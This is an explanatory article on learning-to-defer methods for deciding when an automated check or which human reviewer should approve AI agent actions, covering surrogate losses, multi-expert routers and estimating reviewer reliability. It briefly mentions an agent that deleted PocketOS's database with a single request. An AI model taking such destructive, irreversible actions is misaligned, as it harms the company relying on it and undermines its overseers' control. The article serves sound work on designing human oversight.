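To find the router with the smallest combined loss, a company would normally train a model by adjusting its internal numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count of mistakes stays flat, then jumps when a decision flips. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that this makes the loss computationally intractable to minimise for most kinds of model.

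Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that falls gradually as decisions improve. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the model gives a score to each possible answer and one to "ask the reviewer", and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss for each past case is

−log(share of the right answer) − [reviewer was right] × log(share of "ask")

The first term rewards the model for favouring the right answer. The second rewards it for favouring deferral, but only on cases the reviewer got right.

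Suppose that for a certain kind of change, approval is right 70% of the time and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. At its minimum, the surrogate gives "approve" a share of 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or 37%, "block" 16% and "ask" 47%, so the system defers. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, "approve" would get 44% and "ask" 38%, so the machine would decide. Both outcomes match the optimal rule. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also produces the rule that minimises the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is consistent, and gave a second version for cases where some mistakes are worse than others.

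Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, whereas a real router has limited examples and a fixed design. Mao and colleagues therefore also ask for realizable H-consistency, where H is the set of rules that the chosen design can represent. If H contains a perfect rule, minimising the surrogate should find it. Later work showed that the 2020 surrogate fails this test, though newer ones pass it.

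### Training together or adding a router later

Mozannar and Sontag train the machine and the router together, so that the machine can concentrate on cases the reviewer gets wrong. In their example, cases fall into two groups, and the reviewer judges the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained alone fits both groups badly. With joint training, it can leave the larger group to the reviewer and learn the smaller one well. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training separate models of the machine's and the reviewer's reliability (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1).

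Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the categories, the jointly trained system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the separately trained one.

Specialising in this way could be risky at an approval gate. In the 200 trials, the winning version did not reward the machine for learning cases that the expert got right. An automated check trained this way might learn little about ordinary database changes, because the engineer handles them so well, and so be a poor substitute when the engineer was on holiday.

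Many companies buy their automated check and can't retrain it, so they have to add a router to a fixed model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. A router that uses only the case works with any model and can detect unfamiliar cases. A router that uses the model's confidence can also catch ambiguous cases, provided the confidence is a good guide to mistakes. Neither design learns a reviewer's weaknesses unless someone supplies data about them. Madras and colleagues found that simple confidence thresholds added to a finished model could not adapt to a reviewer who was unreliable for one group, but a router that also used the details of each case could.

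More elaborate routers don't always perform better. Yu and colleagues took a fixed model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and compared ways of choosing which of 1,208 days an expert should review. They set a penalty of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. Their learned estimate of the model's errors ranked risky days slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Yet Chow's rule, which uses only that confidence, had an average penalty of 0.42 per day, against 0.57 for the learned estimate. Two routers adapted from learning-to-defer methods averaged 1.05 and 1.31, higher than the 0.60 for a cost-sensitive threshold with no reviewer.

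Yu and colleagues point out that the learned estimate had to pick out risks of around 1% from only 1,195 training examples. About 98 of those were errors. A company with a handful of recorded agent disasters would have even less to learn from, so a threshold on a well-tested confidence score is a sensible place to start. But the result comes from one river and a model whose stated probabilities already matched how often it was right there. The learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six of 12 alternative models.

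### What the rule takes for granted

The optimal rule assumes that each action has a right answer. One engineer might consider deleting a year of old logs sensible while another considers it reckless, and they can disagree because they accept different levels of risk as well as because one knows more. Such disagreement makes it hard to estimate how reliable each reviewer is. A company can make this easier by writing down what counts as dangerous before it collects answers, and by letting reviewers answer "unclear". It would then be training the router on its own policy, which is probably the most it can expect for borderline actions.

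Training also needs a record of the reviewer's past decisions, alongside the right answers. Approval logs usually contain the decisions but not whether they were correct. Mozannar and Sontag note that collecting expert answers for a whole dataset may be too expensive. In one experiment, they used expert answers for only 5,000 images to predict where the expert would err on 50,000 others, then trained on both sets. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate confidence models. The expert was again simulated, this time from the answers of people who had labelled the images.

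Yu and colleagues' method needs no recorded decisions, only the reviewer's overall accuracy. That is much easier to get, but a single figure can't show that an engineer is excellent with tables and poor with permissions. Old records are also a weaker guide when a reviewer's reliability changes. Most methods assume it stays fixed, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. In live use, the router may also receive results only for the cases it deferred.

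The costs in the rule are usually guesses. Yu and colleagues call their 100:3:1 ratio illustrative and repeat the comparison with the cost of a miss ranging from 1 to 500. The invented company's break-even point also depends heavily on that cost. A reviewer would need to beat the check by only one percentage point if a missed danger cost 1,000, but by 50 points if it cost 20.

Costs also depend on the policy itself. On the company's figures, blocking every database change has a cost of 1.90, against 2.10 for the automated check. No sensible company would block them all, because its agents could then never change a database. A cost of 2 may be fair for an occasional needless rejection, but it is far too low when every useful change is refused. The cost of a review varies too, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as rising and falling with the queue of cases waiting for an expert.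 Before adopting a rule, a company should test it with several plausible sets of costs and check what it would block.

The assumption that each action can be judged separately fits agents worst. An agent might copy a customer table to a new location, redirect the website to the copy and delete the original. Each step could look reasonable, but the deletion is safe only if the copy was complete, and a reviewer who sees only the deletion can't tell whether it was.

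*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) adapts the rule to decisions made in sequence. At each step, the method estimates whether deferring now would lead to a better long-term outcome than waiting until the next step, taking into account later chances to defer. The router can call in a person before the machine's choices have ruled out better options. In the database example, it might trigger a review before the website starts using the copy. The method achieved a better trade-off between outcomes and the number of deferrals on simulated and real data, but it relies on a model of how each action affects the situation that follows. A company would find such a model hard to build for an agent with access to dozens of tools.

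### Judging a whole task

A simpler way to handle a sequence is to let the agent finish and then decide whether a person should review the result. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), that can test rules for making that decision. A company sets a target for the share of tasks that must end successfully, instead of putting a price on each mistake, and READY searches for the cheapest rule that meets the target.

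Chatrath and colleagues tried it on 750 clinical audits with 16 agent systems. In one kind of audit, the agent had to determine from a patient's records whether they had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A deferral rule accepted verdicts above a chosen level of confidence and sent the rest to human review. The overall success rate is

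(share accepted × success rate of accepted tasks) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewed tasks)

The rule applies only after the agent has finished, so changing it can't change what the agent did. This lets READY test many confidence thresholds on saved runs without rerunning the agent. It chooses a threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The rule passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate meets the target, which guards against a threshold that did well by luck.

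Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without human review, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review it will need, since a company also has to know whether the agent's confidence drops when it is wrong.

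These figures assume a success rate for the human reviewers. READY calculates the lowest such rate at which the rule would still pass. Suppose a company accepts 70% of an agent's tasks without review, the agent gets 85% of those right, and the target is 80% overall. Reviewers would then have to get at least 68% of the remaining tasks right, before any allowance for chance. The company can compare that figure with its own reviewers' success rate, though the tasks they receive are likely to be harder than average.

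Replaying saved runs can't test a rule that has a person step in before the task is finished, as most approval gates do. If a reviewer rejects the fourth command, the agent may try another route, ask a question or give up, and the saved run contains none of these. Chatrath and colleagues say that testing such rules requires running or simulating the agent again under each one.

Reviewing a finished task also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single request. A company can avoid this by letting an agent work on a copy of the database, so that a person reviews all the changes before any reach customers. Payments and outgoing messages can similarly wait in a queue for review, unless the agent needs a reply to continue.

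## Choosing among several reviewers

When several reviewers are available, the router estimates what each option would cost for the action at hand and picks the cheapest. Leaving the decision to the automated check is one of the options. With the invented company's earlier losses (100 for a missed danger, 2 for a needless rejection and 0.5 for a review), and 5% of each kind of action dangerous, the expected costs per action are:

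| Who decides | Database changes | Access grants | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 2.10 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Database engineer | 1.60 | 3.60 | 4.60 |
| Security engineer | 3.35 | 1.35 | 4.35 |
| Finance officer | 5.10 | 4.85 | 1.85 |

Each specialist gives the lowest loss in their own field. In the other six pairings of reviewer and action, human review is worse than none. With equal numbers of each kind of action, sending every action to its specialist gives an average loss of 1.60, compared with 2.43 for the check alone.

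According to the table, the check rather than the security engineer should cover for the database engineer during a holiday. A change that can wait until the database engineer returns should wait if the loss from the delay is less than 0.50.

The choice depends on the kind of action and on how likely the particular action is to be dangerous. A specialist is worth consulting instead of the check only when the chance of danger is above 2.5% for a database change, 3.3% for an access grant or 1.1% for a payment. The threshold is lowest for payments because the check is so poor at judging them.

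Research on learning to defer calls the reviewers "experts", whether they are people or models. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that when all mistakes are equally bad and consulting an expert carries no penalty, the decision should go to whoever is most likely to be right. On database changes, that rule would rank the database engineer, who is right 94% of the time, only slightly above the finance officer, who is right 91% of the time. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) allows more general penalties, such as a weight on each expert's mistakes plus a fixed penalty for consulting them. If the penalty also depends on the right answer, a missed danger can count for more than a needless rejection.

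### One score for each reviewer

To train a router without a ready-made table of costs, Verma and colleagues extended Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss to any number of reviewers. The model gives a score to each possible answer and another to each option of the form "ask reviewer *j*". A formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss for each past case is

−log(share of the right answer) − sum over all reviewers *j* of [reviewer *j* was right] × log(share of "ask *j*")

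The first term is the same as in the single-reviewer version. The sum has one term per reviewer, which rewards choosing that reviewer only on cases they got right. In use, the system picks the option with the largest share. Verma and colleagues proved that this loss, like the original, is consistent.

In the earlier example, approval is right 70% of the time and the database engineer 90%. Suppose we add a security engineer who is right 75% of the time and a finance officer who is right 55% of the time. At the minimum, each option's share is its chance of being right divided by 1 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.55, or 3.2. "Approve" gets 22%, "block" 9%, the database engineer 28%, the security engineer 23% and the finance officer 17%. The action correctly goes to the database engineer, who is the most likely to be right.

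A company can also estimate how likely the chosen reviewer is to be right. It divides the reviewer's share by the share left over after all the "ask" options, which here gives 0.28 ÷ 0.31, or 90%. This estimate is sensitive to training errors. If imperfect training gave the engineer 40% and all three reviewers together 80%, the engineer's estimated chance of being right would be 200%. An error in one reviewer's share also distorts the estimates for the others.

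Verma and colleagues therefore offered a second loss, called one-vs-all, which treats each reviewer as a separate yes-or-no problem. They compared it with the softmax loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using four simulated experts. One expert always guessed at random. As the other three improved, the softmax version's estimates of the guesser's ability became less accurate, while the one-vs-all version's estimates stayed accurate. At an approval gate, the softmax error could make an unqualified reviewer look competent just because their colleagues are good.

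The two losses also differed in accuracy when Verma and colleagues added between two and ten experts of increasing ability. On photographs of galaxies and skin lesions, the softmax system sometimes did worse than a model with no experts, which never happened with one-vs-all. On hate speech, the two did about equally well. For the skin lesions, the researchers had no individual doctors' answers, so they simulated dermatologists, such as a melanoma specialist who was right 75% of the time on melanomas and 15% on everything else. For galaxies and hate speech, they used human annotations but corrupted many of them to create weaker experts.

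### Routing around a fixed check

A company that can't retrain its automated check can treat it as one more expert and train only the router. Mao and colleagues call this two-stage deferral. With just the check and the database engineer, their surrogate loss for each case is

[cost of the check's answer] × log(1 + exp(*a* − *b*)) + [cost of the engineer's answer] × log(1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

where *a* is the check's score and *b* the engineer's. If only the check was wrong, the second term disappears and the loss falls as the engineer's score rises above the check's. If both were right and the review was free, both terms are zero and the case has no effect on training.

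Earlier losses for several experts were consistent but, like the 2020 surrogate, lacked the stricter property of realizable H-consistency. Mao and colleagues' new losses have this property, both for a fixed model and for one trained jointly with the router. For joint training, they also prove a bound on the system's error rate. With two possible answers and three reviewers, that rate exceeds the best achievable by at most five times the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum, provided the model is flexible enough.

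With more than two options, the guarantee for a fixed model assumes that at most one of them is right on any given case. That can be reasonable when each expert knows a separate set of categories, but approval gates will often violate it. On a routine database change, for example, the check and all three employees may well be right. The guarantee for the check and a single reviewer doesn't need this assumption.

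In artificial data for which a perfect rule existed, the new joint losses came close to 100% accuracy and the older ones did not. On ordinary images the gains were small. The experts were again simulated, two for joint training and three for a fixed model, each perfect on its own range of categories:

| Images | Joint training: Verma and colleagues' loss | Joint training: new loss | Fixed model: older loss | Fixed model: new loss |
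|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 64.1% | 65.4% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6% | 51.1% | 45.8% | 46.6% |

On the house numbers, the system trained with the new joint loss sent 73% of cases to an expert, compared with 35% for the one trained with Verma and colleagues' loss, and was 0.2 percentage points more accurate. The experiment did not penalize consulting an expert. A company that pays for reviewing time would have to include that cost in training, or it could double its reviewers' work for almost no benefit.

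### Why more reviewers can make a router worse

In theory, an extra reviewer can't make the best possible router worse, because the router never has to choose that reviewer. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that in practice an extra reviewer often does harm when the router is trained with Verma and colleagues' losses.

The problem arises because every share is divided by a number that grows with each added reviewer. With only the database engineer in the example, "approve" leads "block" by 21 percentage points. With three reviewers, the lead shrinks to 12.5 points, and with twenty reviewers who are each right 75% of the time, it would be 2.5 points. As the lead shrinks, the model increasingly fails to learn the right answer from limited data. Failing to learn a pattern that the data contains is called underfitting.

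Liu and colleagues' remedy is PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). For each training case, it rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. The dividing number then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are, so "approve" would keep a lead of at least 20 points in the example.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches as they added experts. The error rates below are for the whole system, with the smallest and largest numbers of experts:

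| Images | Experts | Softmax loss | Softmax loss with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 to 20, all simulated | 18.5% → 21.1% | 18.3% → 18.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 to 20, all simulated | 42.7% → 48.0% | 42.1% → 41.3% |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | 2 to 8 real annotators | 15.2% → 16.7% | 15.2% → 13.4% |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 2 real pathologists, then up to 6 simulated | 1.3% → 3.4% | 1.2% → 2.0% |

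The MiceBone result is the most relevant to a company because all the experts were people. Adding six annotators made the ordinary system worse but improved the PiCCE system. With all eight available, the PiCCE system sent them 39% of the images, compared with 56% for the ordinary system. PiCCE reduced the problem but did not remove it, since its error on the colon images still rose as experts were added.

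One-vs-all had estimated reviewers' reliability better in Verma and colleagues' tests, but its performance worsened the most with a large pool. On ImageNet, its error rose from 45.8% with four experts to 66.6% with twenty. PiCCE kept the error at about 42%.

The proof that PiCCE finds the best reviewer assumes that adding this person to a group always raises the chance that someone in it is right by more than adding anyone else would. This might not hold if the database engineer has trained a deputy. If the deputy is already right in nearly every case where the database engineer is, adding a less accurate security engineer who notices different problems would raise that chance more than adding the database engineer. PiCCE may still work in such a team, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

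### Experts who are right together

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces the same problem through the individual steps of training. In the softmax loss, a case counts once for the right answer and once more for every expert who was right. If six of eight experts are right, the case gets seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to actions that almost anyone could review and too little to those where the choice of reviewer matters.

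PiCCE removes the extra weight but introduces another distortion. When two experts are both right, the score of the higher-scoring one rises and the other's falls. A small early lead can therefore grow until the router ignores a good specialist. In an artificial test that Montreuil and colleagues built around a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that another expert also got right.

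Their own method estimates the two things the rule compares separately. One part of the model estimates the probability of each answer, and another estimates each expert's chance of being right, without making the experts compete for shares. The loss is

−log(probability of the right answer) − *w* × sum over experts of log(probability given to what that expert did, right or wrong)

where *w* sets how much weight each expert gets. If the security engineer was right about an action, the engineer's estimate rises whether or not a colleague was right too.

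Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily. It was about 92% accurate with each pool, compared with 91% for a model alone and 86% for PiCCE. It was also the most accurate method at every pool size on CIFAR-10H, where the experts were 5 to 20 people who had labeled the same kind of photographs. On a forest-cover dataset with five trained models as experts, it was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a model alone.

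Separate estimates suit an approval gate better than competing shares, because a company can use them directly in a cost formula and check them against later results. But the gain over using no experts was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and half a point on forest cover. Even a good router helps little when a large pool of reviewers has overlapping knowledge.

### Reviewers who are seldom the best choice

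A router can also neglect a specialist because their speciality rarely comes up. If 90% of a company's agent actions are database changes, a router that never consults the finance officer will look accurate overall while misrouting every payment. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for routers added to fixed models.

MILD (Margin-based Imbalanced Learning to Defer) changes how training compares two experts' scores. It divides the gap between them by a number that is smaller for experts who are seldom the best choice, so sending a case away from one of these experts carries a larger penalty. The suggested number grows roughly with the cube root of how often an expert is the right choice. An expert suited to 70% of cases would get a number about 1.9 times that of one suited to 10%.

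In the first experiments, three simulated experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of the image categories. On Tiny ImageNet, the earlier two-stage method sent the third expert only 0.04% of cases. MILD sent that expert 10.07%, and overall error fell from 34.9% to 33.7%. On images of house numbers, error fell from 4.7% to 2.5%.

Cortes and colleagues also ran tests with "real experts", which were trained models, not people. With three of them, the error fell from 11.7% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.5% to 5.8% on house numbers.

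MILD doesn't always send enough cases to specialists who cover few categories. In a five-expert version of the Tiny ImageNet test, two simulated experts each covered 10% of the categories, but MILD sent them only 3.2% and 0.5% of cases. Its overall error was still lower than the older method's. A company should therefore check how many actions each specialist receives and how the router performs on each kind of action, because overall error can improve even when a specialist is underused. Giving a specialist too many actions is a separate problem, which depends on how much work each person can do well.

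### Sending one action to several reviewers

For a high-stakes action, a company may want more than one opinion. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) extends the router to choose the *k* highest-scoring options instead of one. These options can include the machine's own answers. The loss adds up the costs of the chosen options, so it favours the reviewers with the lowest individual costs, even if they all miss the same dangers.

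The benefit of a panel depends on how the company combines the answers. Suppose the database engineer, security engineer and finance officer vote on each database change, and their mistakes are independent. The database engineer alone would catch 80% of the dangerous changes, but the majority would catch only 41%, because the two less qualified reviewers would often outvote the one who saw the problem. Including all three reviewers' time, the vote would cost about 4.45 per change, compared with 1.60 for the database engineer alone.

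Letting either engineer block a change works much better. Together they would catch 89% of dangers, at a cost of about 1.74. But the security engineer's extra catches save 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 for the second review, even before counting the additional needless rejections. Pairing the database engineer with the automated check, as described earlier, still has a lower cost, 1.05, because the check takes nobody's time.

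Verma and colleagues vary the size of the panel from case to case. Their method uses a statistical technique called conformal inference to set a cut-off for the experts' scores, based on cases with known answers. The cut-off is meant to include the best expert at least 90% of the time. The selected experts then vote.

A test on CIFAR-10 compared a fixed panel of five with a flexible panel, using ten simulated experts, some of them perfect on the category in question. When only one or two were perfect, the fixed panel was right less than 80% of the time and the flexible panel about 90%. With three or more perfect experts, the two did equally well, because three votes are a majority of five. A company with one true specialist for each kind of action is in the situation where the fixed panel did worst.

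### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Extra information can change who the best reviewer is. Suppose the invented company can produce a report listing every program that uses a database table, at a cost of 0.30. The report raises the database engineer's catch rate from 80% to 85%, and the security engineer's from 45% to 80%. The database engineer's cost rises from 1.60 to 1.65 with the report, so the company shouldn't produce it for that engineer. The security engineer's cost falls from 3.35 to 1.90, below the check's 2.10, so the security engineer with the report is a sensible stand-in when the database engineer is on holiday.

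*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) formalises this choice. For each expert, the router finds which source of extra information, if any, gives the lowest expected total cost. It then compares the experts on those totals. It has to choose before seeing the information, because obtaining it adds to the cost.

Training the choice of expert and the choice of extra information separately, then multiplying their losses, can give the wrong answer. In one example, choosing the first expert carries a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and choosing the second carries a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. One common form of the multiplied loss gives the experts scores of 0.60 and 0.40, where lower is better, and so picks the second. It counts the 0.90 penalty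 against the first expert even though nobody would use the extra information.

The proposed alternative starts from one reference expert whose unaided answer is known for every training case. The router learns how often this expert is wrong. For each combination of expert and information, it also learns one error rate for the cases the reference expert gets right and another for the cases the reference expert gets wrong. If the reference expert is wrong in 20% of cases, and a combination is wrong in 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the rest, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

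A company can train a router without obtaining every report for every past action. If it obtains one of four reports at random for each action, it can count each result four times to make up for the missing ones. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, spreading a fixed number of reports over more cases usually produced a better router than collecting all four for fewer cases. With 8,000 reports on the fraud data, the average cost was 0.256 when the reports were spread out and 0.263 when they were collected in complete sets. The three experts in each test were models, so the results don't show whether people would read an extra page of evidence or how much it would help them.

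### The records a company would need

Verma and colleagues' router learns from a table in which each row holds the details of a past case, the right answer and every reviewer's answer. An ordinary approval log lacks the right answers and usually records only one person's answer to each action. Even research datasets rarely have the full table. Only eight of MiceBone's 79 annotators labelled every image, and Liu and colleagues used those eight. Training without the experts' answers is a problem that Mao and colleagues leave for future work.

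A company would therefore have to ask several reviewers to judge the same past actions, independently and without seeing what happened next. For each action it would need to save:

- the proposed step, with the earlier steps and the state of the system at that moment
- exactly what the approval screen showed each reviewer
- each reviewer's answer, including "unclear" or a refusal to judge, and the time they took
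- the automated check's answer and its stated confidence
- the right answer under the company's written policy, and how the company established it
- an estimate of the harm if the action was dangerous, or of the delay if it was safe

The size of the exercise depends on how many dangerous actions each reviewer has to judge. To measure an 80% catch rate for one kind of action to within about ten percentage points either way, a reviewer has to judge roughly 60 dangerous actions of that kind. If 5% of database changes are dangerous, a random sample would need about 1,200 changes to contain 60. If three reviewers each judge that many actions of three kinds, at five minutes per review, the work takes 900 hours.

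A set chosen so that half the actions are dangerous would need only 120 actions of each kind, or 90 hours in all. The company would then have to use the true 5% rate of dangerous actions in its cost formula, since a router trained on the chosen set would greatly overestimate the danger of ordinary actions. It would also need separate evidence on false rejections, because 60 safe actions give only a rough estimate of a 5% false rejection rate.

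Those 90 hours would produce about 1,080 answers, enough to fill in a table of costs like the one for the invented company. A learned router needs far more. In the MiceBone experiment, eight people had each labelled all 5,697 training images, giving about 45,600 answers for a task with three possible labels. Agent actions vary more than microscope images, so most companies should start with the table and add a learned router only if it lowers costs on actions it wasn't trained on.

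## Estimating reliability from how reviewers agree

A company can estimate how reliable its reviewers are without knowing which past actions were dangerous. It asks several reviewers to judge the same actions, and the Dawid-Skene model uses the pattern of their answers to estimate each reviewer's reliability and the probability that each action was dangerous. This is useful because the right answers are often the hardest part of the record to fill in, but the model relies on assumptions that can be wrong without any sign in the data.

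### A hidden right answer

The model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when the patient's true state is unknown. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' health before surgery, with no correct scores to compare against. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), the anaesthetists used a standard form for each patient and gave a score on a four-point scale. One of them went through all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

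The model assumes that each case has one right answer, which stays hidden. It gives each reviewer a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often they choose each possible answer for each true answer. When there are only two answers, the matrix contains just the catch rate, the false-rejection rate and what is left over from each. For database changes, the invented company's database engineer has this one:

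| | Engineer rejects | Engineer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Change is dangerous | 80% | 20% |
| Change is safe | 5% | 95% |

The model also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given whether the action is actually dangerous. Under this assumption, a miss by one reviewer among dangerous actions doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same holds for needless rejections among safe actions.

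If the matrices are known, the chance that an action is dangerous follows from Bayes' rule:

chance of danger = *p* × *D* ÷ (*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *S*)

Here *p* is the share of all actions that are dangerous. *D* is the probability that the reviewers would give exactly these answers to a dangerous action, and *S* is the same probability for a safe one. Given independence, *D* and *S* are each the product of the reviewers' separate probabilities.

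### One objection against two approvals

Suppose 10% of actions are dangerous and three people review one of them. The first, who has a catch rate of 0.8, calls it dangerous. The other two, who each have a catch rate of 0.3, call it safe. All three have a false-rejection rate of 5%. The two possibilities compare as follows:

- dangerous: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0392
- safe: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406

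The chance that the action is dangerous is 0.0392 ÷ (0.0392 + 0.0406), or 49%. A majority vote would have approved it. The two approvals are weak evidence of safety because these reviewers approve 70% of dangerous actions.

If the lone objection had come from one of the weaker reviewers, and the other two had approved, the chance of danger would be only 9%. The invented company loses 100 from a missed danger and 2 from a needless rejection, so blocking has a lower expected loss than approving once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%, as it does in both cases. A company that would lose only 10 from a missed danger should block the first action and approve the second.

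### Expectation-maximisation on chest X-rays

In practice the company knows neither the matrices nor the right answers. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known, so expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the two. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) contains data that illustrate this. Three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs.

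1. Start with a guess. At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men, so treat those men as the true cases and score each reader against them. Reader 1 has a catch rate of 85.5%.
2. In the expectation step, use Bayes' rule to calculate each man's chance of having thickening. For the 23 men in whom only reader 1 saw it, the chance is about 11%.
3. In the maximisation step, recalculate the readers' rates, counting each man in proportion to his chance. Those 23 men count as about 2.5 men with thickening and 20.5 without. Reader 1's catch rate falls to about 83%.
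4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The process leads towards the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed answers most probable. Dawid and Skene's abstract calls EM "slow but sure", though it can settle on different values from different starting points. Walter and Irwig give both the majority-based starting estimates and the final ones:

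| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate against the majority | 85.5% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| Catch rate in the fitted model | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| False alarms against the majority | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms in the fitted model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Scoring against the majority made every reader look better at detecting thickening than the model's estimates do. If only one reader notices a real case, the majority label is healthy, so the miss doesn't count against the other two readers. Under the final estimates, each of the 23 men whom only reader 1 flagged has about a 27% chance of thickening, compared with about 6% for each of the 59 men whom only reader 2 flagged.

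The estimates are also less precise than a sample of 1,692 suggests, because catch rates depend mostly on the men who had thickening, and the model puts that group at about 5.4% of the sample, or roughly 90 men. The standard error of reader 1's catch rate is 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Estimates of reviewers' catch rates would have the same problem at an approval gate where about 5% of actions are dangerous.

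### Why three reviewers can be enough

It may seem odd that answers alone can reveal who is right. The simplest version of the model shows how. Give each reviewer a single accuracy, *a*, which is the same for dangerous and safe actions. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂)

Now define a reviewer's edge as 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then simplifies to

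2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of reviewer 1) × (edge of reviewer 2)

Suppose the first and second reviewers agree on 74% of actions, the first and third on 62%, and the second and third on 59%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of the first reviewer's edge:

0.48 × 0.24 ÷ 0.18 = 0.64

The first reviewer's edge is therefore 0.8, and the other two reviewers' edges are 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.3. These edges correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 65%.

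Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 35% would produce exactly the same agreement, because three people who are usually wrong will often give the same wrong answer. The data can't rule this out, so the company has to assume that its reviewers do better than chance. The method also fails if any of the three guesses at random, because two of the products would then be zero and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

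Statisticians call a model identifiable if perfect knowledge of the observable pattern would determine its unknowns. Identifiability doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a modest sample. In the example, the second and third reviewers could easily agree on 55% of 100 shared actions instead of 59%, and the same calculation would then give the first reviewer an accuracy of 104%.

A single accuracy is too crude for an approval gate, where a reviewer may recognise nearly every safe action and miss most of the dangerous ones. Walter and Irwig count what is needed to estimate both rates for each reviewer, together with the share of cases that are positive:

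| Reviewers | Unknowns | Independent facts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three reviewers can answer yes or no in eight combinations. The frequencies of any seven determine the eighth, so the data provide seven independent facts, as many as the model has unknowns. With four reviewers, there are six more facts than unknowns, and a company can use the extra facts to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig suggest using three to five reviewers.

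*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two reviewers can be enough if they both judge two groups of cases and the condition is more common in one group. Their judgments then provide six independent proportions to estimate six unknowns, which are each reviewer's two error rates and the frequency of the condition in each group. A company could compare routine database changes with changes made during outages. But each reviewer's error rates have to be the same in both groups, and people probably miss more during an outage.

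### Agreement as a quick ranking

A company that only wants to know who its better reviewers are could skip the model and check who agrees with the others most often. This can work because, under the edge formula, a reviewer with a larger edge will agree with colleagues more often if those colleagues are better than chance on average. In the example, the 90% reviewer agrees with the other two on 68% of actions on average, the 80% reviewer on 66.5% and the 65% reviewer on 60.5%.

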